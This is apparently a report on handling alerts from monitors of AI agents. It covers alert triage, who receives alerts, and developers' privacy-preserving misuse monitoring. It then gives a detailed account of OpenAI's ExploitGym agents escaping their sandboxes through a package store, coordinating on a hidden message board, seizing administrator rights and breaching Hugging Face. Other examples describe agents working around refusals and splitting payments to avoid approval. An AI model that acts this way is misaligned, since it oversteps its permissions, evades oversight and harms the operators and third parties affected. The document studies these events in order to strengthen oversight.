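Ranking alerts helps a reviewer decide which to open first. According to VanCamp, the conventional target for industrial alarms is 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Rankings tend to drift upwards because almost any fault looks critical if one imagines enough further failures after it, so VanCamp advises judging an alarm by its direct consequences. Low-ranked alerts may never get read, so the company should record those as unread and have someone examine a random sample of them.

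Batching collects minor alerts and delivers them together, for instance once an hour. It reduces interruptions but not total reading time. If alerts arrive evenly, an hourly batch delays each one by an average of 30 minutes. That delay would be fine for an alert about a draft with saved versions, but it would make an alert useless when salaries are about to go to thirty managers. A button that approves a whole batch would also make reviewers more likely to approve alerts out of habit.

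Suppression stops an alert from appearing. In the hospital study, one patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Many came from a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message. But they report that American regulators and a medical-device association have warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms.

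A suppression rule is safest when it is narrow. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a customer whose product sales kept setting off an alarm because the product's name contained "drop table", also a command that deletes part of a database. The security team could not switch the alarm off, because a real attacker might use that command. A rule that exempted only the sales page would have kept the alarm working everywhere else. The company should also give each suppression rule an owner and an expiry date, and keep counting the hidden alerts so that it notices if their number jumps.

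Adding context to an alert addresses distrust more directly, because the reviewer can see why the alert might be real. The hospital monitors recorded seven heart signals but displayed only two at the bedside, and sometimes the only clear signal was not on the screen. Using all seven, the nurse scientists could classify 94% of the alarms they judged. In later laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each was valid, although a heavy workload reduced the benefit.

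For the payroll alert, useful context would include the refusal, the agent's task and whether anyone had approved access to salaries. Snowflake's monitor cleared its authorised testers using this kind of information. But the context may be wrong or out of date. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team had spent time investigating strange traffic from a new security tool because nobody had told them about the tool. If the agent supplies the context, it may also explain away its own violation.

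Rotating reviewers gives each person fewer alerts in a row. By Turan's formula, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles all 125 actions has an average reliability of about 48%, while two who split them would average 77%. The limited evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey was too small to rule out a benefit, and it did not examine breaks within a shift.

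Rotation can also waste what reviewers have learned about the systems they monitor. The analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study relied on knowledge of the network built up over time. A reviewer new to the payroll department's agents might not know which backup folders matter. Short shifts within a stable team would keep more of that knowledge than moving people between teams.

An AI model can also sort alerts before a person sees them. This saves the most time on easy cases but can fail on hard ones. On Turan's difficult set, the guard had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Nobody reads the alerts that the model closes, so wrongly closed ones go unnoticed. People should therefore review a random sample of closed alerts, and certain severe events should bypass the model.

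The most durable remedy is to narrow the agent's permissions so that the event cannot happen. Unlike the other remedies, this prevents the violation as well as the alert. If the company locked the folder with the backup copy, the payroll agent could not open the file, and no reviewer would have to judge whether it should have. Similarly, updating the old versions of Java would have ended those alarms.

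Narrow permissions can interfere with legitimate work, however, and each refusal gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around it, as the payroll agent did. Staff who tire of blocked tasks may also give an agent far more access than it needs. A company that tightens permissions should check how many requests for exceptions follow, and whether its agents have started using other files or accounts.

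### When a miss would be catastrophic

One objection to reducing alerts is that a single missed catastrophe could do more harm than any number of false alarms. If an agent could disable a hospital's servers, a few thousand wasted reviews seem acceptable. The cost rule in the previous section supports this objection, since it justifies an alert on even the slightest suspicion when the potential harm is large enough.

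An alert prevents nothing if everyone ignores it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* points out that designers do not always realise frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore an automated aid. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. The monitor had detected the problem, as the detection tool did at Target, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

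The objection and the reply can both be right, depending on how much the extra alerts reduce reviewers' attention. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one raises recall from 0.6 to 0.9, so the monitor detects 50% more violations. If reviewers act on 90% of real alerts under the strict setting, the loose one stops more violations only if they still act on more than 60%. A company can't calculate that threshold from the monitor's error rates alone, because it also needs to know how its reviewers respond to alerts.

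Even attentive reviewers are a weak defence against the worst events. According to HSE's *Control systems*, an operator in a well-designed system is typically assumed to fail to take the correct action 1 in 10 times when it is needed, and 1 in 100 is the best achievable with exceptional care. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, objects that safety studies often claim even the 1-in-10 figure without real justification. If that figure holds, a monitor that detects 99% of catastrophic actions will lead to the right response to only about 89% of them.

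For events of that kind, the company should block the action where it can, or pause the agent automatically, and then alert a person. Where it must rely on a reviewer, the alert should go through a separate channel that carries no routine alerts. That channel's threshold can be very low, as long as the alerts remain rare enough for someone to investigate every one.

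## Which users, staff and model developers should be alerted

A separate channel for severe alerts is of little use if the recipient can't stop the agent, doesn't know its task, or asked for the violation. There may not be one person who has everything a good recipient needs. In the payroll case, the office manager knows what the budget required and the security desk can stop the run, but perhaps neither has permission to see the salaries.

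### Five questions for choosing a recipient

1. Can they act in time? They need to be available before the harm happens, with the access and authority to prevent it.
2. Do they have the context? They should know enough about the task and the rule to tell a violation from an approved exception.
3. Are they implicated? Someone who asked for the violation, or whose mistake led to it, has a reason to dismiss the alert.
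4. May they see the content? The evidence may include salaries, medical records or legal advice.
5. Will they answer for the outcome? People who must account for a bad decision have more reason to investigate properly.

The table shows whom a company that uses agents should typically alert. In the table, the agent's owner means the employee who decides what the agent is for and which permissions it needs.

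| Candidate | In time? | Context? | Implicated? | May see content? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Often, if still working with the agent | Knows the task | If they asked for the violation | Only what they could already open | For their own request |
| Agent's owner | In working hours | Knows the agent's purpose | If they set it up badly | Usually | For the agent's conduct |
| On-call engineer | At any hour | Knows the system, rarely the policy | If a recent change caused the fault | Technical records | For the technical response |
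| Security staff | At any hour in large companies | Know attacks and misuse | Seldom | Most records | For containing the harm |
| Compliance or legal staff | Usually within a day | Know the rules | If they approved the practice | Usually | For meeting legal duties |
| Senior management and board | Seldom | Know little about the run | If they ordered or encouraged it | Yes, but rarely need to | For the company as a whole |
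| Developer | Sometimes, by cutting off access | Knows the model, not the company | If the model caused it | Only by agreement | For the model |

A carefully worded alert can improve some of these answers by supplying context the recipient lacks and omitting content the recipient isn't allowed to see. For example, the office manager's alert could name the backup copy without showing any salaries. But wording can't make an implicated person impartial, so failing the third question can rule out a recipient who does well on all the others.

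For a personal agent, the user and the developer may be the only people to alert. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps a person connects. Users can write custom rules for their agents, and a separate check runs before an agent acts. The user is the right person to ask when an agent may have broken one of those custom rules. At work, the company writes most of the rules, and a user may want to get around them.

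Senior managers and directors are a poor choice to receive alerts first because they are rarely free to act within minutes. They need totals and trends, and they need to hear about any event serious enough to make them reconsider using the agents. But an alert that implicates the manager who would normally receive it should go to someone above that manager, and to the board if it implicates the chief executive.

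### A payment split at the user's request

Suppose a company requires the finance manager's approval for any purchase above $10,000. A facilities coordinator asks the purchasing agent to buy $18,000 worth of desks in two orders so that neither needs approval. At 2 p.m. the agent submits orders for $9,200 and $8,800 to the same supplier. The bank will send both payments at 5 p.m. The company's monitor adds up all orders to one supplier over seven days, so it raises an alert immediately.

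| Recipient | When | What they learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | 2 p.m. | Both orders, the total, the limit and the coordinator's request | Takes charge of the alert and holds or approves the payments |
| On-call engineer | 3 p.m., if the finance manager has not responded | The order numbers and an instruction to hold them | Holds both payments until finance decides |
| Coordinator (the user) | Once the payments are on hold | That finance has held the orders, and under which rule | Explains the request, but cannot close the alert |
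| Security staff | At once, if someone may have stolen the coordinator's account | Login records and the supplier's details | Secure the account |
| Agent's owner | The same day | That the agent agreed to split an order | Changes the agent so that it refers such requests to finance |
| Compliance staff | The same day, if the finance manager confirms a violation | The full record and the coordinator's earlier orders | Look for earlier splits and check whether the company must inform an authority |
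| Senior management and board | In a regular report | The number and value of bypassed approvals | Decide whether the limit or the use of agents should change |
| Developer | Later, if the company chooses | A description without company data | Considers whether the model should refuse such requests |

The finance manager does well on all five questions, and is also the person whose approval the coordinator tried to avoid. The engineer knows little about purchasing but can place a hold that finance can lift an hour later. The company has to give the engineer that authority in advance.

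The coordinator can't be the only person alerted, because they already know about the split and could dismiss the alert and let both payments go out. The alert might also reveal how the monitor works, and the coordinator could then wait eight days between orders next time. The coordinator should still be told about the hold, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as two departments with separate budgets. If compliance staff suspect fraud, they can delay that message while they secure the evidence.

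Accountants call this principle separation of duties, meaning that no one person should control every stage of a transaction. One employee requests a purchase, another approves it, and a third checks the payment against the goods received. The coordinator took over the approval stage by splitting the order, and would control the checking stage too if the alert went only to the coordinator.

An agent can make this harder to notice because the purchasing system may show two parties, the coordinator who requested the desks and the agent that ordered them. The agent was following the coordinator's instructions, so it provided no independent check. In a company too small to separate these roles, an outside accountant could receive alerts about the owner's purchases.

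### Why one person should be in charge of each alert

The company could send the full alert to all eight recipients at 2 p.m. and assume that somebody would deal with it. Each of them could make the same assumption about the others. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Let *b* be what each recipient loses if nobody acts, *c* the cost to whoever does act, and *n* the number of recipients. If *b* is greater than *c*, a single recipient will act. With two or more who have the same stakes and can't confer, the model's symmetric solution gives the chance that nobody acts as:

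$$P(\text{nobody acts}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the loss is four times the cost, that chance is about 6% for two recipients and 21% for eight. Real colleagues can call each other and don't have equal stakes, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. It would also be wasteful for all eight to investigate, since 15 minutes each adds up to two hours on one alert. Eight people would also have read an accusation that may prove false.

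Each alert should have one named person in charge until that person closes it or someone else takes it over. Forwarding the alert is not enough, as the unanswered alarm at Target showed. Messages to other people should name the person in charge and state what, if anything, the reader has to do.

### When the agent splits the payment unasked

Suppose the coordinator asks only for the desks to arrive by Friday. The agent finds that approval will take two days, so it splits the order to meet the deadline. The two orders look the same as before. Snowflake calls this "agent overreach", as opposed to "user-directed misuse", and its monitor covers bypassed approvals of both kinds. To tell overreach from misuse, a reviewer needs a record of the user's request, taken from the system that received it rather than from the agent's account.

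The finance manager should still take charge of the alert. The coordinator is no longer implicated, so they can receive the alert at 2 p.m., confirm that nobody asked for a split and cancel one of the orders. The agent's owner may now be implicated, for instance if they told the agent to avoid delays, so they should not close the alert alone. Engineers should look for splits in other runs, because the agent may treat every user's deadline the same way.

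The developer also has a stronger claim to be told. If the model tends to work around approval limits, changing one company's agent won't protect other companies that use the same model. A useful report would give the model version, the deadline, the limit and the steps the agent took, but leave out the supplier's name and the prices.

Some instructions, such as "get this ordered today, whatever it takes", fall between these two cases. The company should at first treat the user as possibly implicated. Alerting the user immediately could warn someone who is committing fraud, whereas waiting means that an innocent coordinator hears about the hold a little late.

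### What a developer can see across customers

Suppose a model splits a payment without being asked in 1 of every 5,000 purchases. A company that makes 500 purchases a month would see this about once every ten months and might assume it was chance. A developer with 400 such customers could see 40 cases a month and recognise a fault in the model.

Looking across conversations also helps detect attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may indicate an attack. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided tasks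 among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

To connect such events, a monitor needs a record of the earlier ones. But many business customers have bought zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. One reason is that only certain people may read some of their material, such as the legally privileged material and drug-safety reports mentioned in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A law firm that lets a developer's staff examine a flagged conversation could breach its duty to a client, even if the flag is false.

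### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns across interactions while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing would work:

1. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
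2. Automated systems review related interactions together. They look for repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as research, and also for agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop.
3. If the review identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take enforcement action. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may share evidence with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

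The split makes sense in terms of the five questions. The customer may see the content and usually knows whether an apparent attack was an authorised test. OpenAI is responsible for what its models do across all customers and can restrict access to those models. A category and a severity grade may be enough to show that an account needs attention without exposing a client's documents.

They are much weaker evidence that a particular alert is correct. Suppose OpenAI's system had a category for bypassed approvals, caught all 40 of the unasked splits and also wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other purchases. OpenAI would receive about 240 signals a month from the 400 companies, about 200 of them false. If a new version of the model introduced the fault, the rise from 200 to 240 would stand out, because the total would normally vary by only about 14 by chance. OpenAI would know that something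 had changed but would need a customer's help to find out what.

The same limitation affects customers who have done nothing wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given few details of how it will handle false positives. A hospital that wanted to contest a restriction might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI the confidential material the system was supposed to protect.

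*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a promise to keep data from employees doesn't keep it from the company's systems, because the monitoring software has to decrypt the data to read it. Customers also need to know what that software sends back. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes remote attestation among other tools. It lets an outsider verify what software a protected machine is running. The talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because they replace the program that the customer verified.

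OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The paper does not appear to have come out by 4 December 2026, and it is unclear how widely the system is available. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early customers. Snowflake, a design partner, describes the system as recently introduced and plans to feed the system's signals into its own monitor. Without the paper, outsiders can't check OpenAI's central claim that it can trace patterns across interactions without exposing those interactions to its staff.

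### Anthropic's 30-day rule and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic began with the opposite arrangement. Since 9 June 2026, it has by default required customers of its strongest models to accept 30-day retention of prompts and outputs. In November the rule covered six models, the latest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N" jailbreaking as one reason for storing conversations. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and a monitor can detect the pattern only by comparing them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations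 after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

Under this rule, an employee of the developer judges each flag and can read the evidence. This reviewer can dismiss false positives without involving the customer and can compare cases from several companies, but knows less than the customer about who had permission to do what.

The policy reduced confidentiality enough to drive customers away. Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed the questions.

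On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data.

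When a scan finds a possible problem, it produces a "Safety Case". Abdullahi reports that the case lists the category of harm, its own status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team can import the case into its existing alert software, review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives information about the case but not the prompts or responses.

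According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the safety records that the customer stores can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. Reviewers will therefore presumably need their own logs or a tool that opens the flagged transcripts. A company should find out which before an urgent case arises.

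| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who reviews flagged content | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | The content, if flagged | Information about the case | Category and severity |
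| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Previewed; extent of rollout unclear |

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

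Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents, does not run sessions under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so a customer that wants those safeguards has to run its agents some other way. The same documentation allows Anthropic to keep flagged chats for up to two years even under zero-retention arrangements, and it is unclear how that fits with the promise that content stays with the customer.

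While the system rolls out, Anthropic lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention. Its real-time checks still apply to them, but without stored conversations, it presumably can't look for patterns across their requests.

Both systems give the customer more work. The customer must now staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has cleared reviewers on duty, but a twelve-person firm may not. If the firm has little confidential material, it might reasonably prefer that Anthropic's reviewers read its flagged conversations.

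### When the customer or the model is at fault

Sending the full alert to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's login, or when an employee is misusing an agent without the customer's knowledge, because the customer is then a victim and has strong reason to act. Anthropic says the signs its system looks for include stolen or leaked credentials. The customer's knowledge of its own staff is especially useful in those cases.

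The arrangement works badly if the customer is the wrongdoer. Suppose the head of a company directs its AI agents to break into a competitor's network. The alert would go to that person's employees and could show them which activity had been detected. They could then tell Anthropic that it was an authorised test. Sending the payment alert only to the coordinator creates the same problem, but here the whole company is implicated and the developer is the only independent recipient.

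The 30-day rule handles this case better, because a reviewer outside the company can read what happened. The strongest argument against it is that it exposes every honest customer's data to catch a few dishonest ones. Stored data can also leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and that OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data.

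A developer that sees only a category and a severity grade can still suspend an account after repeated severe signals, or require an explanation for continued access. Many of the signals may be false, however, so either measure could penalize customers who did nothing wrong. In disputed cases, an independent reviewer with permission to see the content could tell the developer whether the alert was justified without passing on the evidence. Neither company's announcement mentions such a reviewer. Customers can protect themselves against a dishonest insider by sending each severe alert to two people in different departments, one who is in charge of the case and one who can see how it was closed.

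If the model is at fault, the developer is implicated. A reviewer at the developer might blame the customer's instructions for a split payment, and Anthropic's description of the 30-day rule mentions no alert that would give the customer a chance to disagree. Under the two newer systems, the customer has the evidence and can compare what it asked for with what the agent did. But the developer can't fix a fault if it knows only the fault's category, and a customer may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or a claim for damages. Contracts could help by specifying what a customer will report about a suspected model fault and which details it may remove.

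Both developers also decide what their monitors detect, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither has disclosed its specific criteria. The signals Anthropic named in September were stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. A split order for desks fits none of these. Exame reports that the beta is also meant to detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, which might cover the split that the agent made unasked but not the one that the coordinator requested. The company needs its own monitor for breaches of its purchasing rules, with alerts that go first to the finance manager.

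## From alert to intervention: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

The company in the desk-order example could hold the payments in time because it had agreed in advance who would take over, and when, if the finance manager didn't respond. Every urgent alert needs a similar time limit and fallback.

### The life of an alert

An alert passes through six steps. A monitor raises it, and a paging system delivers it to someone. That person takes charge of the alert by acknowledging it, then assesses whether the violation is real. If it is, or if nobody can tell, someone contains the harm. The alert closes when the company understands the cause and has decided whether the agent may resume running.

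The table lists a suggested owner, time limit and fallback for each step. It applies to alerts that score 3 on the severity scale, such as the payroll agent alert, where the run continues until someone stops it. The two 30-minute limits resemble OpenAI's, and the others are untested starting points.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Team that runs the monitor | 30 minutes after the action | A run whose check is overdue pauses |
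| Delivered | Team that runs the paging system | 1 minute | The system tries a second channel and a backup reviewer |
| Acknowledged | On-call reviewer | 10 minutes | The run pauses and the backup reviewer takes charge |
| Assessed | Whoever acknowledged the alert | 30 minutes | The run pauses until someone has an answer |
| Contained | On-call engineer | 5 minutes after the decision | A second engineer cuts off the agent's model or network access |
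| Closed | Agent's owner, with the security desk's consent | 5 working days | The agent stays paused and a senior manager takes over |

The last column matters most. An alert doesn't pause the agent, so a timer has to. Acknowledging the alert should not stop that timer, because a reviewer could acknowledge it, get distracted and leave the agent running.

The steps up to containment take 76 minutes if everyone uses all the time allowed. The payroll agent could pay out its budget long before then, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

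The company also has to decide who may pause an agent and who may restart it. Pausing should take less authority, because an unnecessary pause usually just causes some delay, but restarting an agent by mistake can let the same violation happen again. The on-call reviewer should be able to pause a run without asking anyone, but restarting it should require a second person who has seen every earlier alert about that agent.

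### Choosing how much to stop

| Response | What it prevents if the alert is right | What it costs if the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | That action, though the agent may find another route | A retry or a short delay |
| Remove a tool | Everything the agent would have done with the tool | All work that needs the tool |
| Pause the run | Further actions by this agent, but not by others | One delayed task |
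| Stop all similar runs | The same violation by other agents | Delays to every task, including harmless ones |

A broader stop needs stronger evidence. Let *H* be the harm a stop averts if the alert is right, and *W* the work it wastes if the alert is wrong. The stop is worthwhile when the probability of a real violation is above:

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W + H}$$

Suppose 400 runs share one setup and a monitor flags one of them. Pausing that run would avert $5,000 of harm if the alert is correct and waste $50 of work if it is false, so the pause is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is correct is above about 1%. Stopping the other 399 would avert a further $100,000 of harm or waste a further $20,000 of work, which requires a chance of about 17%. Alerts from the loose setting described earlier are correct 7% of the time, so one of them would justify the pause but not the broader stop. The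 reviewer could pause the flagged run at once and stop the rest if further evidence confirmed the alert.

A pause is less disruptive if it is easy to undo. For the long-running model described earlier, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the monitor was triggered by mistake. Alerting the user is suitable when the agent has made an honest mistake, but not when the user requested the violation.

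### Signals and decisions, May to July 2026

OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted. Agents that got stuck used the store to leave each other notes and to reach the internet, and eventually they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. The dates and times below are in UTC and come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

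On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first note, asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did with this information.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which software probes machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found the agents using the package store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

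Heavy agent activity made the store unavailable late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July and responders opened a security incident. They found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, with the known weakness blocked, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

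The chronology lists no OpenAI alert between then and 19 July. On 9 July the company's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got there through the store instead. This is the same pattern as in the payroll case, but here OpenAI mentions no alert. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and spread through them over the next two days. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face itself cut off their access on 13 July.

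Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

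On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether that day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July and shut down one last copy from the same model family on 29 July.

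The narrower responses in the previous table were all too weak in this case. The refusal on 9 July blocked one action, but the agent found another route. The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed a credential and some of the store's functions, but agents got around them soon after the evaluations restarted. Pausing a single run would have achieved little once its discoveries were on the message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left in the store.

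### Detection, knowledge, classification and authority

| Date | What came to light | Who knew | How they treated it | The evaluations or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message board and internet access | An internal team | Not disclosed | No reported stop |
| 27 June | Port sweep and message board | On-call responders | As activity from an evaluation | Continued |
| 5 July | Outage and unauthorised administrator | Responders and their leaders | As a compromise of the package store | Resumed on 7 July |
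| 8–13 July | No reported alert | Nobody, as far as is known | – | Continued |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Responders, then executives | At first, as unrelated to Hugging Face | Stops began after 5 hours 34 minutes |

The detection failure was worst from 8 to 13 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the company does not intend, but they were not active in these evaluations. The alerts that did arrive came from tools that look for intrusions and outages. None of these tools was designed to detect that agents on separate tasks had started working together.

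Before 5 July, though, the main problem was that people did not share what they had found. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had found it on 27 June, but OpenAI's technical report states that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If one record attached to the package store had included both observations, whoever opened the incident on 5 July would have seen them.

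Classification failed in a different way. The responders of 27 June correctly identified where the port sweep came from, and this may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are expected to probe things, which security analysts would call a benign trigger. But the evaluation only gave the agents permission to attack their assigned targets, which did not include the package store. On 5 July the responders treated the event as a compromise and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a reason to look for another flaw.

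It is also unclear who could have stopped the work. The on-call staff "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else made the final decision. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart on 7 July. Its later promise to clarify decision rights suggests that staff may not have been sure who had the authority to decide.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) captures what went wrong up to 7 July, but it fits the following week less well because responders apparently had no alert to respond to. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

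It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight when judging the response in June. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, and a team could not complete its hacking tests if it stopped each one over a port sweep. The response to the May observation is harder to excuse, because an agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it has crossed a clear boundary, whatever its task is.

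### Limits of the outside review

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In an update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described their task as assessing the models' behaviour.

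Their review is therefore good evidence of how the agents cooperated, but it can't establish how staff handled the warnings. The observation in May, the decision of 27 June and the first response to the outage came before the review period, and the slow stop on 19 July came after it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI's report describes the firm as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

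OpenAI's account is the only public source on the human decisions, and it gives little detail. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The reasoning behind the decision of 27 June would be especially useful to other companies. The staff may not have known about the internet access, may have known and considered it harmless, or may have hesitated to interrupt the researchers. Better record-keeping would help only with the first of these problems.

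### OpenAI's action plan

Section IX of the technical report sets out the remedies. Those for monitoring and incident response include:

- a notice to security and research staff, with a goal of sending it within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces;
- a page at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, with authority for the people paged to end the experiment;
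- a pause if the teams cannot conclusively establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false;
- software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and to halt all evaluations of a given type;
- a list of behaviours that require escalation, graded by severity;
- clearer rights to decide on pausing, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restarting.

OpenAI made its teams responsible for pausing the work, although CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues would pause it automatically. In August OpenAI wrote that its teams were "expected to pause the relevant activity" and that it was still working on the software for unanswered pages. The difference matters because a tired or hesitant team can miss a deadline that software would enforce.

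The most useful change may be the escalation list, which is due to include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Both the observation in May and the findings of 27 June would have qualified, so staff would not have had to judge for themselves whether the message board was important.

However, the wording of the 30-minute rule leaves a gap. The responders on 27 June could have concluded within minutes that the port sweep was only an evaluation and closed the alert as false. A better rule would require a pause unless someone can show that the agent had permission for what it did.

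This monitoring requires extra computing even when no run stops. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the monitored activity. In August the rule covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

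### Thirty minutes against thirteen hours

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one worker, a small unit of Hugging Face's production system, to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's own time limits are much shorter. If a check came 30 minutes after the first action, and the notice and the assessment each took another 30 minutes, staff would order a pause after an hour and a half. At the pace of the July incident, that would have left more than 11 hours to prevent the wider damage.

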